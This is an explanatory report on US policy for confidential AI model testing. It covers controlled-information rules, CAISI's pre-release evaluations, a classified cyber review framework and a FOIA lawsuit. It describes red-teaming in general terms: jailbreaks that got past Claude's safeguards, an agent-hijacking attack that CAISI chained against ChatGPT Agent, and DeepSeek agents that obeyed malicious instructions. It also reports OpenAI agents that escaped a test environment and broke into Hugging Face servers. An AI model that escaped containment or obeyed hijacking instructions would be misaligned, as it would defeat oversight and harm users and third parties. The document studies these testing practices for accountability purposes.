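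Agencies may not cite the Act as their authority for marking something CUI. A company that hands over a report can at least say which parts it considers confidential. The Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* provides a notice for this purpose, stating that particular pages may contain trade secrets or privileged commercial information exempt from disclosure. Officials still have to judge whether the company's claim is right.

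A document can remain CUI even after an agency has released it to someone under the Act, because such a release does not always count as making it public. A CUI marking also does not determine whether a whistleblower may lawfully disclose something, and employees keep whatever protection other laws give them.

### What it costs to hold CUI outside government

Agencies must use Special Publication 800-171 to set security requirements for outside holders' computers, unless the underlying law or a special agreement sets different ones. The standard comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. It covers matters such as who can log in, what the system records and how the organisation responds to a breach.

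Defense contractors have had to meet requirements based on this standard since 2017, while many civilian contractors have had no comparable duty, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). In January 2025 the government first proposed extending the standard to contractors generally, and it issued a revised draft on 23 June 2026. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported on 7 October that the rule was still pending. Procurement lawyers expected it as early as the end of the year.

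The draft would require contractors to report CUI incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, up from eight hours in the 2025 version. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days and said the shorter timetable would be "difficult and costly". Close readers of the draft disagreed about where the reports would go. The National Law Review's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026) describes a central government portal, with a separate one for Defense contracts. The US Chamber of Commerce told officials that contractors still seemed to need a different contact at each agency.

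The Defense Department has meanwhile had trouble checking whether its contractors comply. The second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, due to start on 10 November 2026, was to require outside assessments more widely, but in July the department suspended it for a "top-to-bottom" review. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that first-phase self-assessments continue. Contractors must still protect CUI and report incidents. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the department acted partly because firms were struggling to meet the existing standards.

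If established defense suppliers find this hard, a university department or a five-person evaluation firm probably will too. It might need a separate computer system for a few hundred test questions, plus someone who understands the standard. The draft contracting rule uses the third revision of NIST's standard and the Defense Department uses an earlier one, so an organisation with contracts under both might have to satisfy two versions. Mistakes could also be expensive, because the False Claims Act penalises false claims for government money. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule On CUI And CUI Incident Reporting Would Create New Requirements* (2026) says the Justice Department has recovered over $80 million in cybersecurity settlements under the Act since October 2021.

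AI evaluators have a further difficulty because they have to put their questions to a model, and if it runs on its developer's servers, controlled questions end up there too. Under the draft rule, a cloud provider that processes CUI for a contractor must meet security requirements equivalent to the government's "moderate" standard for cloud services. The evaluator might therefore have to find out whether the developer's service qualifies, or persuade the developer to provide a copy of the model to run on the evaluator's own secure system. Larger evaluators with government contracts are more likely to manage this, which could leave this testing to a few organisations that depend on the government for work.

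### Unclear marking, and the government's replies

The 2009 count of labels and the order's description of the patchwork were official criticisms of the old system for too much control in some places and inconsistent control in others. Some of these problems remain after the reform. An industry source told Starks that many contractors do not know exactly what CUI is despite their best efforts, and that agencies do not always mark it clearly. Kyzer (2026) similarly complains in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* that contractors still struggle to tell what they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it.

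Unmarked information that qualifies as CUI must still be protected, so a cautious contractor may treat everything from an agency as controlled. Officials also have an incentive to over-mark, since leaving a mark off a sensitive report could cause a leak, while an unnecessary mark usually causes a delay that few people notice. The order tells officials not to designate information as CUI when there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies. This rule is meant to counter over-marking, but it only works if officials admit they have doubts.

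The standard form is the government's main answer for contractors. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework As Part Of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) notes that industry had long asked for more guidance and that the form may make expectations clearer. The drafters also dropped a uniform training requirement and an eight-hour deadline for reporting material that might be CUI. The Information Security Oversight Office says it is reviewing every Specified category, aiming to move more of them to the Basic rules, and that any new authority with its own special controls will face a very high threshold.

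These are sensible changes, but the form's usefulness will depend on the judgment of the official who fills it in. The Registry has no obvious entry for AI evaluations, so one agency could reasonably put a set of cyber tests under information systems vulnerabilities while another could reasonably leave the same tests unmarked.

### Federally funded research and the 1985 policy

University research, by contrast, starts from a presumption of openness. In 1985, a few years after the dispute over cryptography papers, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary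 research and product development. If national security requires control over such results, the government is supposed to classify them. Any other restriction needs a basis in statute.

CUI can conflict with NSDD-189 because its legal basis can be a regulation or a government-wide policy as well as a statute. If the White House created an AI category by memorandum alone, an agency's decision to apply it to the results of a university's fundamental research would be hard to reconcile with the directive. The draft contracting rule avoids the conflict by excluding from CUI the federally funded basic and applied research that NSDD-189 covers at colleges, universities and laboratories.

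A university can lose this freedom by accepting restrictions on its work. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* lists CUI and prepublication review among the terms staff should examine before accepting an award, because they can affect how export controls apply. A group that borrowed controlled test questions from CAISI might therefore have to keep that project separate from its ordinary research, and perhaps exclude some foreign students from it.

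Suppose researchers discover a prompting technique that greatly improves a model's advice on growing viruses. A university team working on an ordinary federal research grant could publish it unless the government classified it or a statute restricted it. A firm that developed it under contract for CAISI might have to treat it as CUI, if officials could find a category. Neither the directive nor the CUI rules would cover a developer that found the technique with its own money, so the developer could publish it or keep it as a trade secret.

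## Confidential model testing by the US government's AI institute, 2024 to May 2026

A developer that keeps a dangerous finding to itself can still let government scientists test the same model. CAISI has done this testing in the United States since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The testing is voluntary and depends on agreements with developers. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had published detailed results for only a few.

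### The 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. Both companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

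A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions without creating duties a court would enforce. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these two memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement did not include their texts or any confidentiality terms, so it left open what government staff may repeat, whether a company can ask for cuts to a report, and who decides if the two sides disagree about publication. Separate nondisclosure agreements may cover these points, but the announcement does not mention any.

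General law gives the companies some protection anyway. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. CAISI may also have to mark a company's documents as controlled unclassified information.

Federal agencies can also use a more formal contract, the cooperative research and development agreement. By law, an agency that signs one may not disclose trade secrets it receives from its partner, and it can protect some results of the joint research for up to five years. NIST lists such an agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit. In its announcements, NIST has not said whether any agreement with a model developer takes this form.

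### A new name and new terms

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would be renamed CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." CAISI would stay inside NIST and keep making voluntary agreements with developers. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models.

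Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. But CAISI continued to test American models, and in July 2025, a month after the announcement, it was looking for security flaws in a new OpenAI product.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The trade publication MeriTalk identified the earlier partnerships as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither account gives the old or new wording, so it is unclear whether the rules on publication changed.

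In 2025 the Commerce Department gave CAISI the task of leading "unclassified evaluations", but according to the announcement, the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. This presumably allows officials to use secret knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, in their questions. Officials could classify any results that met the usual conditions, and a company's own researchers might then need security clearances to read and check all of CAISI's findings about their model.

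### How a test works

CAISI can test only what a developer gives it. In the May announcement, NIST said developers frequently provided models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets CAISI test for knowledge that refusals would otherwise obscure.

The fullest description of such access is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company gave both institutes versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Testers also received information, much of which would be very useful to a real attacker: documents on the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed rules on prohibited requests, and live scores from the classifiers that detect harmful requests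 and answers.

Other agencies have much of the expertise that CAISI needs. In November 2024, CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members included the National Institutes of Health, the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members jointly develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming exercises. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

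In the first two published tests, CAISI and UK AISI examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other with methods and interpretation. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried the model on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for problems, such as badly written prompts, that might make the model look weaker than it was. They fixed these problems, ran the full set of tasks, reviewed the results and wrote a report.

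In many tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. The testers' program sent it a description of the task, ran each command it proposed in an isolated virtual computer, and sent back the result so that it could propose the next one. In the US cyber tests of o1, each model got ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read the transcripts and commented on how hard and realistic the tasks were (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

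The institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release, but warned against taking the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release. The announcements of the agreements give CAISI no power to delay a launch.

The Sonnet report appeared four weeks after the model did, and the o1 report 13 days after o1. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* had already mentioned the joint testing of Sonnet. OpenAI's own safety report on o1 mentioned that the institutes had tested a version of the model but did not include their results. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings on either model, while CAISI published its own, so each institute apparently decided for itself what to release. The public summaries do not show whether the developers also had a say.

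### What the reports on Sonnet and o1 contained

In most of the tests, the new models were fairly close to the best of the older models that the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber, 40 public tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, "apprentice" tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US machine-learning improvement, average score | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
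| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. On the US cyber tasks, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The gap for o1 was four tasks, and the standard error on its score, calculated by the report's method, is about eight percentage points. The o1 result is more convincing than the standard error suggests, because NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* adds that o1 solved every task any comparison model had solved, plus three more in cryptography.

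The table has two figures for o1 on the UK apprentice tasks because the institutes published both. The summary on NIST's website gives 36%, which would put o1 behind the best comparison model, while the technical report gives 46%, which would put it level with that model. Sonnet's score in the previous month's summary was also 36%, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The error, if it is one, is small, but readers could find it only because the institutes published both documents.

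The two institutes also provided a partial check on each other, since either set of results alone could have given readers too simple a view. The US tests showed o1 ahead on cyber tasks, but in the UK tests it did no better than the best comparison model on apprentice tasks and worse on easier ones, where it scored 79% against 90%.

For biology, CAISI used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Sonnet scored well below human experts in most categories. When the testers gave it specialised software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it scored higher than the experts on questions about those sequences. A report that gave only the scores obtained without the software could have led readers to conclude that the model was much less capable than a specialist.

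CAISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with a series of publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST wrote in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that both results were consistent with earlier research on other models, and that safeguard tests alone could not determine a model's risks. The institutes had published enough for outsiders to reach their own conclusions, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety".

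An independent researcher could repeat much of the US work, because it used public benchmarks on models that anyone could soon use. Most of the UK cyber tasks were private. The o1 results are also harder to check because the institutes tested an early version that had faults in its tool use and did not have all the safeguards planned for release. A researcher who got different results from the public version would not know whether the institutes had made a mistake or the model had changed.

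### Flaws that developers fixed in 2025

The testing is also meant to find weaknesses while the developer can still fix them. The clearest American example is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for its user. CAISI had early access to it and later tested the released version. The team found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought an attacker could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time.

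A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed it within one business day. Publishing the details before the fix would have put users at risk with little benefit to anyone else. OpenAI described the flaws in general terms in September, about two months after the July exercise.

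Anthropic published its own account on the same day. The institutes had tested several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, and had found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, improved its detection systems in response to others, and restructured its safeguards after one particularly serious attack. It was still using another attack to improve its defences when it published. Anthropic does not say which institute found which weakness, so CAISI's contribution is unclear.

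The companies' accounts are good evidence that confidential testing can lead to real repairs, but weaker evidence of how well the defences worked afterwards, because the companies chose what to include. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50% success rate was based on, and neither company lists every problem the testers reported. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

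### Public assessments of Chinese models

CAISI was much more open about its testing of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need an agreement with the company to test them.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In simulated tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as advanced American ones to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report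 was clear that "American AI dominates". An agency whose department head presents its findings this way has an interest in the result, so outside checks are more valuable.

CAISI published a second report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. CAISI tested models on the same tasks and gave each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ. It modeled the chance of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when θ and δ are equal. On the published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so if Opus had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would solve it about a quarter of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

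DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6. CAISI also found the two models close on five tests, with V4 slightly ahead on one science and three mathematics benchmarks and one point behind on another science test. But V4 trailed by 14 to 17 points on three others. Two of those used non-public questions, and CAISI had built the third from challenges on a university platform. The eight-month estimate therefore seems to depend a good deal on tests that outsiders can't fully repeat.

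Keeping some test questions private makes sense because a model may have learned the answers to public ones during training. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which prevented it from picking ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI reported a result that favoured the Chinese company too, finding V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can download V4 and run other tests on it.

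### How much the public saw

In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not name the models or give results.

NIST's list of CAISI posts from June 2026 includes at least four evaluation reports: one on Sonnet, one on o1 and two on DeepSeek. But the total of 40 evaluations seems to refer to work under agreements with developers, which would exclude DeepSeek. That leaves two full reports, both from 2024, with no obvious successor on the list. Even if the list is missing a few reports, the public has seen detailed results from only a small fraction of the evaluations.

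The figure is hard to interpret because NIST did not explain what counts as one evaluation. Testing a model for both cyber and biological risks might count as one evaluation or two, and so might testing an early version and a later one. Some of the 40 may have been brief checks with too little to report. A report on an unreleased model could also reveal a company's plans to its rivals. None of this explains why there was no report on any of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, whose safeguards CAISI had helped to test.

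### Whether the testing needs this much secrecy

The best argument for confidentiality is the access that CAISI gets in return. Companies would be unlikely to give unprotected models and a list of known weaknesses to testers who planned to publish them. Both developers also said that long-term work with the institutes achieved more than a single test before release. Anthropic was in daily contact with its testers during critical phases. Staff can be more candid about unfinished defences if they don't expect the details to become public.

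This justifies keeping the attack methods, transcripts and unprotected models private, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the conclusions. In November 2024, the institutes reported publicly that they could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, and Anthropic kept working with them and gave them extensive access. OpenAI also kept working with them after the report on o1. Companies might react differently if the institutes reported that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which would be far more damaging than confirmation that jailbreaks work. But the record up to 2026 does not show that publishing results leads developers to stop cooperating.

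Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI also has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. A dissatisfied developer could give it less time for testing, provide an older version of a model or stop taking part. There is no public evidence that any developer has threatened this or that CAISI has softened a finding as a result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting either.

Suppose the developer of Heron 200, the imaginary model from earlier, reports a score of 70% on its virology questions. CAISI tests a version without safeguards, finds better ways to draw out its knowledge, and gets 85%. CAISI can tell the developer that its estimate is too low, and experts from TRAINS can check CAISI's work. If CAISI publishes nothing and the developer doesn't mention the disagreement, everyone else will keep citing 70%. A university virologist could test Heron after its release, but the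 public version would refuse to answer many of the questions that CAISI's version answered.

CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing a short record of each evaluation once the model is on sale. The record could give the model's name, the dates and subjects of the tests, whether the safeguards were on, and whether CAISI disagreed with the developer's conclusions, none of which would give an attacker usable instructions.

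## The unpublished US review framework and the halt to public test reports

Until May 2026, CAISI published little of its testing but could publish when it chose to. Over the summer, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop releasing assessments, and President Donald Trump put national security officials in charge of reviewing the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The administration then completed its review rules but showed them only to companies.

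### How the publications stopped

Within a week of announcing new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the announcement page. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link led to an error message on 11 May and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the change.

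In June, the Hindustan Times carried a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to the same article, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

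The Journal's unnamed sources disagreed about the motive. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing and that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The White House replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy and working closely together. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged officials to preserve CAISI's powers.

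Nothing in the testing agreements prevented the instruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI had chosen to publish its reports on Sonnet and o1, so officials could end the practice without breaking a promise.

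The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, whose last fixed deadline was 1 August. CAISI still wasn't publishing in November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Journal's account mentions no exception for Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of them.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

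Trump set out the new review system in section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design it. The Defense Department was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). All three had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but section 3 does not mention CAISI.

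The departments had to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because only cyber capabilities count, Heron 200, the imaginary model that outscored working virologists, could give expert help with growing a virus and still not be covered. CAISI's published tests of Sonnet and o1 had included biology.

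The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others, but the order's wording leaves some doubt about what that determination is. The sentence that gives the director this power follows a clause about setting the threshold, while a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, and the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, both take the order to mean that the director sets the threshold and also makes the final decision on each model.

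A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which are organisations that receive a covered model before its general release. The access is subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property requirements, along with safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders. Trump did not require anyone to publish a summary of what the government finds.

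The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, but the order contains no criteria for choosing one bank over another, for example. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and utilities. A bank could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair its own systems before criminals have it.

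Section 3 also rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, but officials have powers outside section 3. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the *Complaint* (2026) of Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued over the framework, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both worldwide. The department first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review would have had this episode in mind.

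A developer that disagrees with a decision has little recourse under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### A framework for companies only

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and that the administration was talking to many more companies. The next day officials went through the framework with industry staff in Washington. Forlini (2026), in Fortune, described the document discussed there as the current draft, so it may still have been changing.

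The White House did not plan to publish its AI review framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the review process would get the details, which left researchers, legislators and allied governments to guess how the reviews would work.

People briefed on the meetings told reporters that the framework covered closed-source models (those that outsiders cannot download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It also excluded open models, such as the DeepSeek models that CAISI had assessed in public. The exclusion is understandable, since the government cannot arrange 30 days of early access to a model anyone can already download. But it means the framework does not replace the public reports on open models, which had needed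 the least confidentiality.

The Next Web wrote in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but not public. Asked about this, the White House official replied that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified. The official was right that US agencies have no general duty to publish every unclassified document, but they must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and one arrived four days later.

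### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It requested six categories of records. Three concerned the framework: its full text, the companies involved and its legal authority. The others concerned Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the same order.

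The group asked the agencies to expedite its request because new models were going through the review while the public knew nothing about it. The cyber office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite a request, and the science office asked the group to deliver the request another way.

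Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. It sought what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", including the criteria for access to the models. It told the court that it was not seeking classified information, and it expressly excluded the benchmarks and thresholds. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and produce the records by the end of the month, with an index justifying anything they withheld.

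The science office released 132 pages in mid-September, with nearly all the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that he had learned little beyond the names of two officials in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Protect Democracy's lawyer told him that the group would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree on a timetable soon.

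The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for both programmes, and the terms on which companies took part in Gold Eagle. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to hand over the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

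The cyber office refused in a letter of 30 October, on behalf of all four defendants. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a site that reports on AI, describes the accompanying index record by record.

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
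|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners cleared for early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index shows that the government was clearing trusted partners at least five weeks before the date on the framework. It sent the 28 messages over 12 weeks, more than two a week on average, so early access was already a working system. The index has no entry for the terms of participation in Gold Eagle.

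### Whether the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The government claimed it for the framework and the trusted partner messages, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, which treated the framework as unclassified.

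Someone may have classified the framework after that remark. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after they receive a FOIA request for it, but only one document at a time and with the personal involvement or direction of the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official. Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives no date or level of classification. The letter's phrase "grave damage" does not show the level either, since it falls between the "serious damage" that defines Secret and the "exceptionally grave damage" that defines Top Secret.

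The official may also have been imprecise, and the seven pages may contain a classified threshold among ordinary procedures. In that case the government should release the procedures, because FOIA requires agencies to disclose any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages.

Either explanation has to account for officials having shown the framework to companies. If any of the staff at the August meeting lacked security clearances, officials could not lawfully have shown them a classified document. The trusted partner messages raise the same difficulty, because the government had sent them to private firms.

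Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits withholding. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. Because the framework is a government document about how to review models, the statute seems unlikely to cover all seven pages, though it might protect a passage that drew on a company's threat report.

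The claim under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, is more convincing. According to the government, the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted to the cyber office. Companies often guard such lists, and a rival could use one to approach the customers. But the exemption would not obviously protect the standard officials used to approve some customers and reject others.

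Exemption 5 protects records exchanged within the government that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The letter mentions the privileges for communications with the president, discussion before a decision, and lawyers' advice to clients. The draft executive order easily qualifies, since it predates the signed version by nine days and includes legal discussion with the Justice Department. The government also identified that draft as its record on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, so the public still doesn't know what legal basis the government claims for either.

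The privilege for discussions fits the finished framework less well, because it generally covers advice given before a decision, and the White House had already called the framework complete. The government has a better argument under the privilege for presidential communications, which can extend to finished documents. Under either privilege, a court would want to know why a document that officials had gone over with outside companies still counted as internal.

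Judges often decide these cases on sworn statements from the agency. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, restated that the agency must give reasonably specific reasons that logically fit the exemption, and that nothing in the record may contradict them or point to bad faith. Protect Democracy could offer the August remark as contradictory evidence, but it would be modest evidence because an unnamed official made it to a reporter and courts usually defer to agencies about harm to national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

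Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, it might not see any test results, because its request excluded the classified benchmarks. The framework's text would let outsiders judge whether the review process was sensible, but they would still have to trust the government about what any given model could do.

### CAISI's staff and the White House

The Associated Press report of 8 November also included a concern about CAISI's independence. Two former officials said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

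CAISI was in a weak position to resist. The director it hired in April had lost the job within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was serving as acting director. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing.

Critics told AP that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The former officials described a change in reporting lines, but neither is quoted as saying that anyone had changed a result. While CAISI publishes nothing, however, the public cannot compare its findings with what the White House later announces. A published report would make it harder to change a finding quietly, because the staff who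 wrote it and the developer could both see the difference.

### What outsiders could still publish

The halt applied to CAISI and did not stop private organisations from publishing. In August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy cited both in its complaint as evidence that detailed public analysis was possible within about six weeks of a serious incident. It also pointed out that the people working on fixes could not tell whether the government's framework tested for this kind of failure.

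In October the AI company Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem. A private company's benchmark can be useful to other researchers, who can examine its design and debate what a score means. It differs from a government assessment because outsiders usually lack CAISI's access to unreleased models without safeguards and to specialists in other agencies. A score from the public version of a model reflects both what the model knows and how often it declines to answer. The government also does not have to respond to the score.

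### The case for a secret benchmark

The best argument for secrecy is that if the NSA published its hacking tasks, a foreign intelligence service could work out which kinds of attack the agency knows how to detect and which it does not. Hickok accepts this point but criticises the rest of the order. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House has similarly argued that some national security tests may contain classified information.

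Public tasks would also lose their value as a test once models had learned the answers in training. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to avoid the review by holding a model's measured performance just below it.

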